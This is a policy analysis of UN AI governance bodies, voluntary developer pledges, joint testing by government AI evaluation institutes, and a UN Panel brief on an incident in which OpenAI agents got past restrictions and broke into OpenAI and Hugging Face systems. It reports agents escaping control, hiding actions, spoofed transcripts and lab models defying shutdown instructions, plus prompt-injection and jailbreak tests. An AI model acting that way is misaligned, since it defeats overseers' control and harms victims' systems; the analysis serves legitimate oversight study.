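A voluntary promise can be reviewed if someone has put their name to it, it describes something an outsider can observe, and it has a date. Several current proposals nearly meet these conditions, including the child safety pledge and the footprint disclosure that Guterres proposed in Geneva. Tanner and colleagues write that he also wants all AI data centres to run on renewable energy by 2030. Outside the UN, developers can describe how they manage risk under the reporting framework of the Hiroshima AI Process, a voluntary G7 scheme that governments updated in May 2026. Altman told the Council that companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can keep them safe.

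| Promise or proposal | What outsiders could check | What would stay hidden or disputed |
|---|---|---|
| Connect a distressed child to human help | How a public chatbot responds when testers write as children | How often it fails with real children |
| Disclose the environmental footprint | Whether the company published figures on time and in full | Whether the figures are right, unless auditors see the meters |
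| Run data centres on renewable energy by 2030 | Published power contracts and the electricity mix at each site | Whether certificates bought elsewhere should count |
| Report under the Hiroshima framework | Whether the developer filed a report and what it changed since the last one | Whether staff do what the report describes |
| Build only with strong evidence of safety | Very little until someone defines "strong evidence" | The company's internal tests and decisions |

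The child safety pledge shows how such a review could work. Suppose a company signs it. Testers in ten countries write to its chatbot while posing as 12-year-olds, each in a local language, and record whether it offers human help. They send the company the results, give it a month to reply, and then publish both the results and the reply. At the next Dialogue, the Co-Chairs set aside an hour for the cases where the company and the testers disagree. Testing in local languages would be important because, according to Richardson, UNICEF told a side event in Geneva that AI harms are worse for children who do not speak English.

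None of this needs a treaty. The company joined by choice, the testers use a product that is already on sale, and the Co-Chairs control the agenda. The Panel could also contribute. Tanner and colleagues report that it plans thematic briefs on child safety, the environment and the effectiveness of governance instruments. It could summarise the evidence on whether such pledges work without ruling on a particular company.

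A review of this kind would make it harder for a company to win praise for a promise and then ignore it. It could also have practical consequences, since an education ministry that will never inspect an AI laboratory can still refuse to buy from a company that failed the test. Aneja and Gupta want the Dialogue to equip governments and campaigners with procurement standards, disclosure requirements and incident-reporting mechanisms, so that enforcement does not depend only on the good faith of the powerful.

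National and state laws can supply firmer commitments. Tanner and colleagues write that California's SB 53 has public reporting provisions covering four categories of risk, and that California and New York have coordinated their definitions of an AI incident. If other governments did the same, the UN could compare the reports that domestic law required companies to file.

Such reviews would have serious limits, however. A company that expects to fail a review can decline to sign, so reviewers would mostly examine the more careful developers. Signatories would learn to prefer vague promises, and any of them could withdraw after a bad result. Participants in the July discussion complained that outsiders learn little about how frontier laboratories manage risk except from the documents the companies choose to publish. Political attention can also fade. A month after the update to the Hiroshima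 framework, the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their summit texts.

A UN reviewer would also be unable to check some voluntary arrangements. In June 2026 Trump signed an executive order under which developers may give the federal government up to 30 days of access to certain frontier models before release. The process for deciding which models qualify is classified, so an outside body could record that the scheme exists but could hardly establish whether a company had done what it agreed to do.

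Above all, a company's pledge does not make its home government accountable for anything. To settle concerns between states, governments would have to make promises of their own. Xinhua reports that Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Such a ban would probably fall partly outside the two bodies' mandate, because a state's weapons programme is a military matter. A promise to notify other governments when an AI agent from one country breaks into computers in another would fit the mandate better, as long as no armed force was involved.

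The gap critics point to is therefore real, but it can be partly filled. A review could start with just one willing company and a one-page pledge. Covering companies and governments that refuse to promise anything would take national law, pressure from large buyers or a treaty.

### Why the Panel's chairs decline to give advice

Some supporters would not want the Panel to take on such work even if it could. Co-Chair Yoshua Bengio told reporters on 1 July that policy recommendations would politicise the Panel's work and "pollute" its ability to provide scientific evidence, according to Global Issues' *UN Artificial Intelligence Panel Launches Report Ahead of Global Conference* (2026). Co-Chair Maria Ressa said the members had clear differences but found a shared language in the science.

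The mandate requires the Panel to be "non-prescriptive", so the two had little choice, but their reasoning suggests they would turn down a power to make recommendations if the Assembly offered one. The 40 members come from 37 countries, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. They may agree that a safeguard fails in one test out of five and still disagree about whether governments should ban the product, because that also depends on how much risk a society will accept and what it would lose without the product. If the Panel made recommendations, a government that disliked them would have a motive to attack the evidence behind them.

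Restraint has not protected the Panel from every attack, since the United States called it an overreach before it had published anything. Restraint is also hard to maintain in person. Xinhua reports that in a September speech to the Security Council, Bengio called for a common definition of AI incidents, a shared reporting mechanism and international agreements to promote AI that is safe by design. He kept these proposals out of the Panel's report, but diplomats may not separate his own policy advice from his role as the Panel's Co-Chair as carefully as he does.

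Bengio's argument is compatible with review, because whether a company published the figures it promised is a question of fact that can be answered without giving policy advice. But a finding that a named company broke its commitment would bring much the same political pressure, especially if the company's home government defended it. That is a good reason to have the Panel supply evidence and governments or a separate group of reviewers judge conduct, but not a reason to keep the Dialogue as it is.

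### The UN as coordinator

The Dialogue's organisers have also argued for a limited role. Before the Geneva meeting, Co-Chair Rein Tammsaar said the forum should connect existing initiatives without duplicating them. Amandeep Gill, the Secretary-General's technology envoy, called it a "dialogue of dialogues". Officials stressed it would complement other efforts and not centralise them, according to Digital Watch's *UN prepares first Global Dialogue on AI governance ahead of Geneva meeting*. At the July discussion, a participant said the UN's most plausible role was like an orchestra conductor's, working through existing institutions instead of creating new frameworks.

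There is plenty to coordinate. Within about six weeks in the summer of 2026, AI was on the agenda of a G7 summit, the Dialogue, two other UN-linked meetings in Geneva and a world conference in Shanghai. The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency for communications technology, also launched a commission of roughly 44 political leaders, UN officials and company executives. The UN has a similar problem internally. Richardson writes that a survey found 508 AI tools in use across UN bodies, many hard to locate and some duplicating others. The UN launched an online hub in Geneva to bring them together.

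A coordinator could, for example, make incident reports easier to compare. If California, the European Union and Japan each count incidents differently, nobody can tell whether a rise in one place reflects more accidents or a broader definition. UN staff could publish a guide that matches the categories and shows where they differ. They would need no authority over anyone, and the guide would make a later review much easier.

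But the UN can coordinate countries' work on AI only if they want to pursue the same goal. The United States promotes Pax Silica, a partnership on supply chains for chips and AI, while China is setting up a World AI Cooperation Organization. Participants in the July discussion feared that the two together would encourage people to see AI governance as a contest between two camps. The UN can invite members of both to exchange information, but it cannot make them share any.

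Coordination could also be a first step. At a Geneva side event that Richardson attended, the Swiss diplomat Jorge Cancio asked for realistic expectations and small, steady steps. Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, also wanted "quick wins", but as part of a path towards an AI governance agency. She argued that verification systems and neutral technical processes could help rebuild confidence between governments. Cancio and Robinson could support the same projects for the next year or two.

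### Whether talks become an excuse

A harsher criticism is that meetings like the Dialogue do harm by making inaction look respectable. A minister can attend in Geneva, express concern, and tell voters that the government is working on the problem with 192 others. Each new report also gives governments a reason to wait for the next. Aneja and Gupta come close to this criticism when they write that researchers, campaigners and affected communities had already documented many of the harms under discussion, and that the main challenge now is acting on this knowledge. Kratsios expresses a similar suspicion with the phrase "purely symbolic", though he wants governments to do less together and Aneja and Gupta want them to do more.

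UN officials reply that leaders now have the evidence. At the launch of the Panel's report, Guterres said that leaders can no longer claim the scientific data is unavailable, according to Mila. UN News (2026) quotes Gill as saying that the report's findings on inequality are "on the record, independently verified, and impossible to set aside".

A shared report helps against a government that claims not to know the risks, but it has much less effect on one that knows the evidence and thinks growth is worth the risk. In September, Trump set aside warnings about AI before the UN General Assembly, comparing the people who made them to those who had warned about global warming.

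The charge rests on a weak assumption, that governments would do more if the talks did not exist. Aneja and Gupta do not name a government that dropped or delayed a measure because of the Dialogue. The European Union did postpone the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems by 16 months in the summer of 2026, but it did so through its own legislation. The talks also did not stop other leaders from asking for more. Roytburg reports that the leaders of more than 20 mostly European countries called for binding safety measures before the Assembly opened in September.

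Discussion is probably most likely to become an excuse for inaction where the facts are already clear. Aneja and Gupta therefore want the Dialogue to separate questions that still need deliberation from harms that are already thoroughly documented. For the documented harms, participants would move on to what they expect of companies and governments, including mandatory disclosure and enforceable limits. The Co-Chairs could begin without new powers, because governments do not negotiate their summary. They could list the documented harms there and record beside each one what every delegation said it had done since the previous meeting, so that readers could see which governments had reported no action.

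## The case that review will grow among AI safety institutes

Review of AI systems may develop first outside the UN, in the government institutes that already test them. The Panel can summarise research on a model, but its members have no right to run the model. The AI safety institutes of Britain and the United States employ staff to test models, and leading American developers give them access to some models before release. Both institutes belong to the network, where government testers from nine countries and the European Union compare methods. On this view, a government that wants to know whether a developer kept a safety promise will turn to people who can run the test. Review would then grow out of the institutes' routine work, whatever the General Assembly decides in 2027.

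The argument is persuasive about the institutes' skill but weaker about their authority. They mostly depend on developers to hand over unreleased models, and in September 2026 a request from the White House was enough to disrupt British testing.

### From Seoul to San Diego

The network began with a statement of intent on cooperation in AI safety science, released at the AI Seoul Summit on 21 May 2024. On 21 November that year, ten institutes and government offices met in San Francisco and launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. They came from Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. In the network's *Mission Statement* (2024), they described themselves as technical organisations that would help governments and society understand the risks of advanced AI and suggest solutions.

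The International Network of AI Safety Institutes kept that name for about a year. In early December 2025, its members met in San Diego, alongside the research conference NeurIPS, and renamed it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* confirmed the change on 9 December and announced that Britain would serve as Network Coordinator. The trade publication MLex reported the change under the headline *International Network of AI Safety Institutes renamed without ‘safety’*.

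The new name describes a narrower job. A mission to promote safety gives an institute a reason to object when a model looks dangerous, whereas an institute that measures can report a number and leave the judgement to others. The members' joint work had concentrated on measurement from the start, so the change in practice was smaller than the name suggests.

The same ten members remained in July 2026, according to UK AISI's account of a meeting in Seoul that month, *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). Neither that account nor the British government's announcement mentions a common budget. In the joint tests, the institutes divided the work and brought in their own experts. Australia, for example, drew on researchers from five organisations, including the national research agency CSIRO and the AI institute of the University of New South Wales,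 according to the Australian Government's *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). This arrangement is cheap and needs no treaty, but a cut in one country's budget could remove a tester from the next exercise.

The members spent much of 2026 writing down what they agree on. In February they published eight areas of consensus, which appear in UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. They agree, for instance, that evaluators should decide what they want to find out before they start, report how uncertain their results are, and make the main findings clear to non-specialists. They left five questions open, including how much to publish about tests of dangerous abilities.

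In July, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published a longer guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). It is for independent evaluators who run existing tests and use software, often another AI model, to grade the answers. The guide does not cover attacks on a model's safeguards, tests of AI agents, measurements of how likely a model is to misbehave, or the interpretation of results. Evaluators can therefore use it to produce sound scores, but not to judge which scores should worry a government. The network's members plan further guidance, with particular attention to agents.

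### Three joint tests

The network's practical experience comes mainly from three exercises.

| Exercise | Participants | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October–November 2024 | The United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore, with input from other members | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension, and questions in 14 languages |
| February 2025 | Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya, South Korea and the United Kingdom | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards against five kinds of harm in ten languages |
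| July 2025 | The same nine | Four unnamed models, one of them closed | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking challenges |

#### The pilot: one model, three scores

In the first exercise, three teams tested the same model on the same school mathematics problems. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives accuracies of 96.4 percent for the American team, 94.8 percent for the British and 89.9 percent for the Singaporean. The teams exchanged code and logs, read the transcripts together and found two causes for the differences. Their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways, and they had set different limits on how long the model could reason. After the corrections, Singapore's figure rose to 96.2 percent.

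A gap of six and a half points hardly matters in school mathematics, but it would matter if governments had agreed to require extra safeguards for any model that scored above 92 percent on a dangerous skill. With the same gap, two governments would have applied the rule and the third would not have. The teams disagreed, opened their records to each other and settled the matter, which is close to a small-scale version of a consultative function.

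The teams' scores on the reading test differed because of their methods, so debugging could not remove the difference. The American team scored the model at 82.7, Singapore at 77.5 and Britain at 73.3, on a scale that combines two kinds of accuracy. The Americans had asked the model to reason step by step and had spent extra time refining their instructions, while the other two teams had used basic ones. Each score was fair for a different kind of user, since some write their instructions carefully and others do not. The teams found that reporting the range of results across approaches described the model better. The 2026 guide recommends that evaluators always mark answers by the same criteria, but allows them to vary the instructions when they want to see the best a model can do.

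#### Ten languages

The American team had also found that the model did much better in English than in languages such as Yoruba and Swahili. The second exercise focused on language. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that the participants translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, violent crime, non-violent crime, intellectual property and "jailbreaking", or attempts to persuade a model to break its rules. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages. Japan and Australia repeated the Japanese and Mandarin tests on slightly different computing set-ups, and native speakers checked an AI judge's verdicts.

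Safeguards in other languages were usually a little weaker than in English, but within about 10 to 15 percent of the English results. Protection against jailbreaking was the weakest. In several languages, including Malay and Kiswahili, the models sometimes gave a warning but still supplied part of the harmful instructions.

These figures come from a single run per language and few human reviewers, some of whom changed their minds when they saw the same prompt again. Literal translation also caused problems, such as an English name left in a Farsi sentence. Anyone reviewing a child safety pledge in many countries would face the same problems, and a company would cite them all to dispute a bad result.

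#### Agents that act

In the third exercise, the participants moved from testing chatbots to testing agents, which use software tools to carry out tasks. The European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025) accompanied a network meeting in Vancouver that July. Singapore led the work on fraud and data leaks, and Britain led on hacking.

The first strand tested whether two agents would refuse harmful requests, such as finding a fake passport, and ignore malicious instructions hidden in files they were asked to read, such as one to send the user's money elsewhere. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that one agent passed about 46 percent of the tasks on average and the other about 23 percent. Some scores in the chatbot exercise had reached about 99 percent. The models and tasks differed,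 so the results are only loosely comparable, but the drop is large enough to suggest that a model that gives safe answers as a chatbot may still take unsafe actions as an agent.

The Canadian team found that in tasks where the user meant no harm, agents sometimes scored better in Farsi than in English, apparently because they were worse at following the hidden instructions in Farsi. The team expects agents to become less safe in Farsi as their command of it improves. A reviewer who saw only the pass rate would have wrongly concluded that the developer had built a safeguard.

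AI judges were also less reliable here. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* found that they disagreed with human reviewers on about 23 and 28 percent of tasks on average and were usually more lenient. In one case they classed a request to move money out of stolen accounts as harmless. Human review is slow and expensive, which limits how many models a small institute could examine in a year.

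In the hacking strand, the British, EU and Australian teams gave two open models 119 challenges and ten attempts at each. They varied one setting at a time to see which affected the results. Doubling the limit on a model's output from 2.5 to 5 million tokens (fragments of words) brought almost no extra successes. Faults in the test itself mattered more. Keyword searches found signs of technical trouble in 13 percent of one model's failures and 40 percent of the other's, and a wrong file name in one challenge directly caused four of its ten attempts to fail. Seah and colleagues also report one result inconsistently. In the detailed analysis, they write that Model E got worse when the testers made its answers more random, but in the list of key findings they attribute this to Model F.

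Such slips are normal in a young science, and the participants said they cared more about method than about results. A review body would have to be more careful, because a developer's reputation would depend on getting the right letter. It would also have to name the models. The second report lists the two models but conceals which one produced which score, and the third does not name them.

### Access by consent

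Anyone can download most of the models in the joint tests. Examining the most advanced systems before release is harder, and each institute makes its own arrangements with developers.

The US institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in 2025, has agreements with five companies. It announced the first two, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024 and later renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk. On 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. It can evaluate their models before and after release, and developers can supply versions with weaker safeguards or none, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). Such versions are useful because, when a model refuses every dangerous question, testers learn little about what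 it could do if someone broke its safeguards.

Tom's Hardware reported that CAISI, a national office, had by then completed more than 40 assessments, some of them of unreleased models. This is the strongest evidence for the institutes, since the UN bodies have examined no model directly.

Still, the companies take part voluntarily, and outsiders learn little about the terms. Trump's June 2026 executive order on early access also relies on requests, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says* (2026). Officials finished the testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared in September. The administration later declined to give key documents to the non-profit Protect Democracy Project, despite an agreement that followed a freedom-of-information lawsuit, according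 to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Foreign governments can hardly treat the scheme's results as a review if even American citizens cannot find out how it works.

Britain's institute, now called the AI Security Institute, also needs developers' consent, and recently it needed Washington's too. In late September 2026 the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to hold back new models from British testers. It wanted to make sure US systems were secure before partners saw the models, according to Deccan Chronicle's *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes a blunter reason: "Because they're American companies".

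Anthropic then limited the British institute's access to its new model, Claude Mythos 5.1, according to *США уступили Британии и разрешили передавать ей ИИ-модели для проверки* (2026) in the Russian newspaper Kommersant. Kelly's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (2026) notes that this was the second time in a month that the company had declined to submit a model. About two weeks later the administration withdrew its request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026), which relied on a Telegraph report.

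The quick reversal suggests that Washington sees some value in British testing, or at least little point in quarrelling over it. But the episode also shows how little the British institute could have done if the refusal had stood. Britain and the United States are close allies and founding members of the same network. A Kenyan or Brazilian tester would have less influence.

Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission can demand access to a general-purpose model to evaluate it, and can fine a developer that refuses. Other governments could make similar access a legal condition of selling AI in their markets. Developers would then be required to give those governments access that they now give voluntarily, though each government would still have to enforce the requirement alone.

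Access does not guarantee a useful result either, as Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) points out in its title. In the pilot exercise, all three teams had complete access to the model but still needed shared logs and weekly meetings to understand why their scores differed. A tester who gets a few days with a model, and no right to see how the developer ran its own tests, may not be able to explain a discrepancy.

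### Ten members and a changed American partner

The network includes one African country and no Latin American one. India, which hosted a global AI summit in February 2026, is not a member. Governments outside the network can read its guides but have no say in what its members test. This is a serious weakness if reviews are meant to settle concerns between states, because the state with the concern will often not be a member. For example, hospitals in a country without an institute may use the same faulty agent as hospitals in Tokyo.

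Small institutes can contribute more than their size suggests. Kenya wrote ten of the fraud tasks for the third exercise and annotated the results in Kiswahili, work that more computing power in London could not have replaced. Adding members one at a time, each with a language or sector that the others lack, would widen the network without turning it into another assembly. It would also make confidentiality harder. The Canadian institute argued in July 2026 for openness about evaluations, with exceptions for sensitive material such as datasets on biological weapons and details of successful jailbreaks. Members may trust each other with such material in a network of ten, but probably not in one of 100.

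China is the most important country outside the network. The institutes can download an open Chinese model and test it without permission, but they cannot make its developer explain an accident. China looks unlikely to join while the United States describes the network as it does now. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says the United States participates partly to "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". China is also setting up its own AI organisation in Shanghai.

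The same statement shows how much the American institute's job has changed. In 2024 it helped lead the pilot exercise as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told CAISI to work on the security of AI systems and help industry develop voluntary standards, and NIST now promises to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. The institute does not appear among the testers in the second and third exercises, although the hacking strand used software it had prepared.

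By November 2026 it had been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), its officials had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the centre's independence. Its measurements may be as good as before. But if it cleared an American model after an accident abroad, the affected government would have reason to ask who had seen the result first.

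Even so, the United States has stayed in the network. It hosted the San Diego meeting, and the network's 2026 guide builds heavily on a NIST draft. The administration rejects global governance of AI but evidently accepts shared work on measurement, a level of cooperation the UN bodies can't count on. It probably accepts this work partly because the network doesn't judge anyone. If the members began to rule on whether American companies had kept their promises, they might lose the partner that gives the network's tests much of their authority.

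### The International AI Safety Report and the Panel

The summits that led to the network also produced a scientific report. Governments backed a shared assessment of the science of AI safety at the first summit, held at Bletchley Park in Britain in November 2023, and an interim version appeared in time for the Seoul summit. The International AI Safety Report (2026) describes itself as a synthesis of evidence on the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, written to support policymaking worldwide. Yoshua Bengio chairs the report and now also co-chairs the Panel.

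The two assessments overlap considerably. Both summarise existing research and leave policy choices to governments. The Panel covers a wider subject and has an official audience in the General Assembly. The Safety Report can go deeper into the risks of the most advanced models and, unlike the Panel, is not limited to non-military AI.

Some duplication is useful, because two groups that reach the same conclusion separately are more convincing than one. The benefit shrinks if they share a chair and rely on the same studies. Duplication also means that a small foreign ministry has to read both reports, and that a government that dislikes a finding in one can look for softer wording in the other. The Panel could avoid most of this by citing the Safety Report on technical risks and focusing its own work on questions that the report leaves out.

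### Informal links with the UN

The network has no formal link to the UN bodies. In its July 2026 account of the network's plans, the British institute describes coordination with standards bodies and jurisdictions but does not mention the UN.

The informal links are more promising and, apart from Bengio, run mainly through governments. South Korea, for example, belongs to the network and hosted its July meeting, and its UN ambassador will co-chair the second Dialogue in May 2027. The Panel's members can already ask the institutes for informal advice and summarise any test an institute publishes.

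This would let the institutes, the Panel and the Dialogue divide the work without any new mandate. Suppose that institutes in Japan, France and Kenya test whether the same agent obeys hidden instructions, a risk from which its developer has promised to protect users. The institutes publish their methods and scores. The Panel compares the results in a thematic brief and explains why they differ. At the next Dialogue, the Co-Chairs invite the developer and its home government to respond. The institutes would supply the skill that the Panel lacks, and the Dialogue would let the many countries without an institute be heard.

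The main obstacle is that the network routinely conceals which model produced which result. If a model is identified only as "Model B", the Panel's summary of the findings cannot help a hospital or a ministry decide what to buy. The institutes could start by publishing results that name the open models, which they can test without a developer's permission.

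## Can the Panel examine what developers do?

The Panel's members cannot run a company's models or read its internal records, but they can read what developers and outside researchers publish. They used this material to examine developers twice in their first year. In July 2026 they covered developers briefly in a broad report on the state of AI. In September they published a brief devoted to a security incident at OpenAI, the closest either UN body has come to reviewing a company's conduct. Both times, they could say little about a company beyond what it had let outsiders see.

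### A report written in three months

The members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote their preliminary report in about three months. They met in person for three days and online more than 60 times. Staff of the United Nations University helped draft the report and answered to the Panel on its content. The members say wider consultation with outside experts is still to come.

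The report runs to 58 pages and lists 386 references, a few of them more than once. Some of its errors reflect the haste with which it was written. The members write in the summary that over 60 percent of jobs in 2018 were new compared with 1945, but in the economics chapter they give that figure for the United States alone and compare it with 1940. They also affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement" with the findings, presumably meaning "unanimous".

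The members sorted the evidence into seven domains:

| Domain | A finding from the report |
|---|---|
| AI science, advances and trajectories | The best score on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions designed to be hard for AI, rose from 8 to 45 percent in 16 months |
| Science, health, education and agriculture | AI helped to screen more than 600,000 people in India for an eye disease caused by diabetes, and patients benefited because clinics could already treat them |
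| The economy | Employment of American workers aged 22 to 25 in jobs exposed to AI fell by about 15 percent relative to others, but Danish data show almost no effect |
| Security, systems and the environment | Attackers who hid instructions in documents or code fooled widely used AI coding agents in up to 84 percent of attempts |
| Human rights, information and democracy | Researchers counted 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries within a year |
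| Culture, autonomy and child safety | An estimated 1.2 million children in 11 developing countries have had their images turned into sexualised deepfakes |
| Management, governance and reliability | Human oversight of AI agents has not yet become a requirement that anyone can measure |

The Panel's central warning, on its web page for the *Preliminary Report*, is that safeguards cannot keep pace with AI's growing capabilities. The Panel also found that private companies produced 91 percent of notable AI models in 2025. As a result, those companies make many decisions about training data, safeguards and release internally.

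The figures all come from existing studies, so Amandeep Gill's phrase "independently verified", in the United Nations press release for the launch, is too strong. The members chose and weighed the evidence independently but did not repeat any of the tests or inspect any of the companies behind it.

### Disagreement and missing evidence

The Panel describes its task as documenting scientific disagreement as well as consensus. It does this best in economics. Cautious researchers expect AI to raise total factor productivity, a measure of how efficiently an economy uses labour and capital, by less than 1 percent over ten years. Others expect the economy to be 5 to 7 percent larger by then. In one scenario of full automation, output grows about tenfold while workers' share of income falls towards zero.

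The members also explain why the estimates differ so much. They cite a large survey in which economists, AI researchers and forecasters mostly disagreed about how labour markets would absorb the technology, even when they assumed the same speed of AI progress. A finance minister can conclude from this that better forecasts of AI's capabilities would not settle the question.

The July report is less balanced on loss of control. The members write that AI systems in laboratories have violated safety instructions in order to avoid being shut down, and that reliable ways of controlling highly autonomous systems are lacking. They do not set out the views of researchers who think a severe loss of control is very unlikely, though they mention those researchers in the September brief.

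Readers also cannot tell where the members disagree. The report represents a "broad consensus", and no member has to endorse every point. If five of the 40 doubted a sentence about AI agents, a government reading it would not know. A short note of dissent, or a stated level of confidence beside each main finding, would solve this without changing the mandate.

The report ends with seven areas where the members cannot yet draw confident conclusions, two of which would matter for any future review of developers. Evidence on whether governance instruments work "remains thin", and there is no standard way to measure and report AI's use of energy and water. The Panel could record that a company had published its environmental footprint, but it could not easily compare the figures with a competitor's.

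### What the report says about companies

The members criticize developers most directly over safety testing. They write that companies largely design the methods used to evaluate them, and that government experts mainly receive the test data that developers choose to share. Without standard independent assessment like that for medicines and aircraft, assurance of safety "largely depends on developer goodwill". They cite the International AI Safety Report, which Bengio also chairs, for this. The Panel presented the criticism to an official UN audience but added no new evidence.

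The case studies treat companies unevenly. One describes how Anthropic's Mythos model can find software flaws, including a 27-year-old flaw in an operating system known for its security. The members name the company and cite its own announcement, along with an account by Mozilla, whose engineers used the model to find flaws in the Firefox browser.

Another case study concerns a 14-year-old boy who killed himself after a chatbot had drawn him into an intense fantasy relationship. The members rely on his mother's testimony to the US Congress and do not name the company. In a third case, a court annulled a presidential election after disputed claims about online interference. The members do not name the platform, although a footnote identifies the court as Romania's.

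Lawsuits and disputed facts may explain this caution. But the report names a company when its product does something impressive, but not when a parent blames a product for a death. Without a name, nobody can use the report to check whether the company later changed its product.

The members were less cautious about policy. The Co-Chairs had stressed that the report contained no recommendations, but it states that "legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". It also calls a UN-based platform "one promising option" for a continuing dialogue between developers, governments and scientists. This advice is mild, but it concerns the UN's own future role, on which governments disagree.

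The members also say they will take the Dialogue's outcomes into account and are ready to take on new tasks from member states. This informally restores part of a link between the two bodies that the negotiators had removed.

### The brief on the OpenAI incident

The Panel released an "advance unedited version" of its first thematic brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, on 21 September 2026, as world leaders gathered in New York. The brief deals with an incident between May and July involving AI agents that OpenAI was training and testing on cybersecurity tasks. The agents got past their restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems without a human directing the individual steps.

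They drew on disclosures by both companies, an outside investigation and wider research on AI agents. The two main documents had appeared less than four weeks earlier. On 26 August OpenAI published a 37-page account of its internal investigation, and METR and Redwood Research, two independent research organisations, published a 91-page analysis, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

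#### How independent the evidence was

The outside investigation gave the Panel evidence beyond the companies' own statements. The investigators, two from METR and one from Redwood, took no payment from OpenAI, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. They worked on OpenAI's premises and examined original records.

But OpenAI decided much of what they could see. Jackson and Ford (2026) report in *The report into OpenAI's escaping models reveals a deeper problem* that the three had six days to analyze well over a thousand long transcripts and more than a million entries on a message board the agents had used. They needed help from one of OpenAI's own models, which had itself taken part in the incident. They received a much more complete set of data only near the end, and they never had access to the unreleased model that ran 95 percent of the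 agents.

Redwood Research reports that roughly 7 percent of the transcripts the investigators evaluated contained spoofed passages, all on a small scale. The investigators gave preliminary answers to seven specific questions and did not attempt a full investigation of the root cause. METR had made that distinction explicit, according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening*.

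OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the text. METR (2026) says that the two sides tried to agree on how to describe each deletion, and that the investigators changed some of the structure, emphasis and tone after feedback from the company. In a summary reproduced by beSpacific (2026), the investigators say that OpenAI removed nothing else important to their conclusions. This is reassuring about the deletions, but it does not cover records the investigators never received.

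The Panel's account begins in May, but the investigators could examine only 26 June to 13 July, and they spent most of their time on the last week of that period. They were not allowed to examine earlier episodes during training or OpenAI's own investigation process. The Panel therefore had little information about the first weeks of the incident except what OpenAI chose to disclose.

Much of what outsiders know about the damage also comes from the victim, Hugging Face. According to Scientific American, the company said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal datasets, and that the company had found no sign of changes to its public models. A company in that position has good reason to investigate thoroughly, but it also has a commercial reason to reassure its customers.

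#### What the Panel concluded

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI uses "loss of control" to mean that people cannot reliably steer, limit or shut down an AI system that acts on its own. In its press release, the Panel said the immediate lesson of the incident was that "basic cybersecurity practices were overlooked" and that safeguards were falling behind capabilities. Its "more insidious and grave concern" was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they do.

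The members concluded from this that stopping the incident did not guarantee that people could control more capable agents. They added that a local failure could spread to other organisations and countries, and that no single company or country sees enough incidents to recognise every new pattern.

They declined to estimate the likelihood or timing of a severe loss of control. They also declined to treat this uncertainty as evidence that AI systems will remain controllable. They described practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options for governments, not as recommendations. Neither the press release nor the Panel's summary of the brief contains a finding that OpenAI broke a law or a promise.

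The first lesson has strong support. Jackson and Ford report that OpenAI staff saw signs of the agents' activity in late May, on 27 June and on 5 July. The attack on Hugging Face followed on 11 July, and the company took another week to understand what was happening. An outside expert told Scientific American that better planning could have limited the breach, although he did not know the details of OpenAI's set-up.

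The incident offers less support for the second lesson. The records show how the agents behaved, but not which parts of their training caused the behaviour. METR wants future investigators to be able to run every model involved, see complete records, interview staff and search the training data for similar cases, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. In a more thorough inquiry, investigators would remove parts of the training data and see whether the behaviour changed. Nobody outside OpenAI has done this for the model that ran most of the agents, so the Panel's conclusion about training depends mainly on the wider research.

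### A fault in the model or in the company?

Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) argue in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* that the Panel treated a corporate failure as a technical mystery. All three work at the AI Policy Lab at Umeå University in Sweden. Researchers there had already questioned the Panel's independence in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* (Tucker, Dignum and colleagues, 2026).

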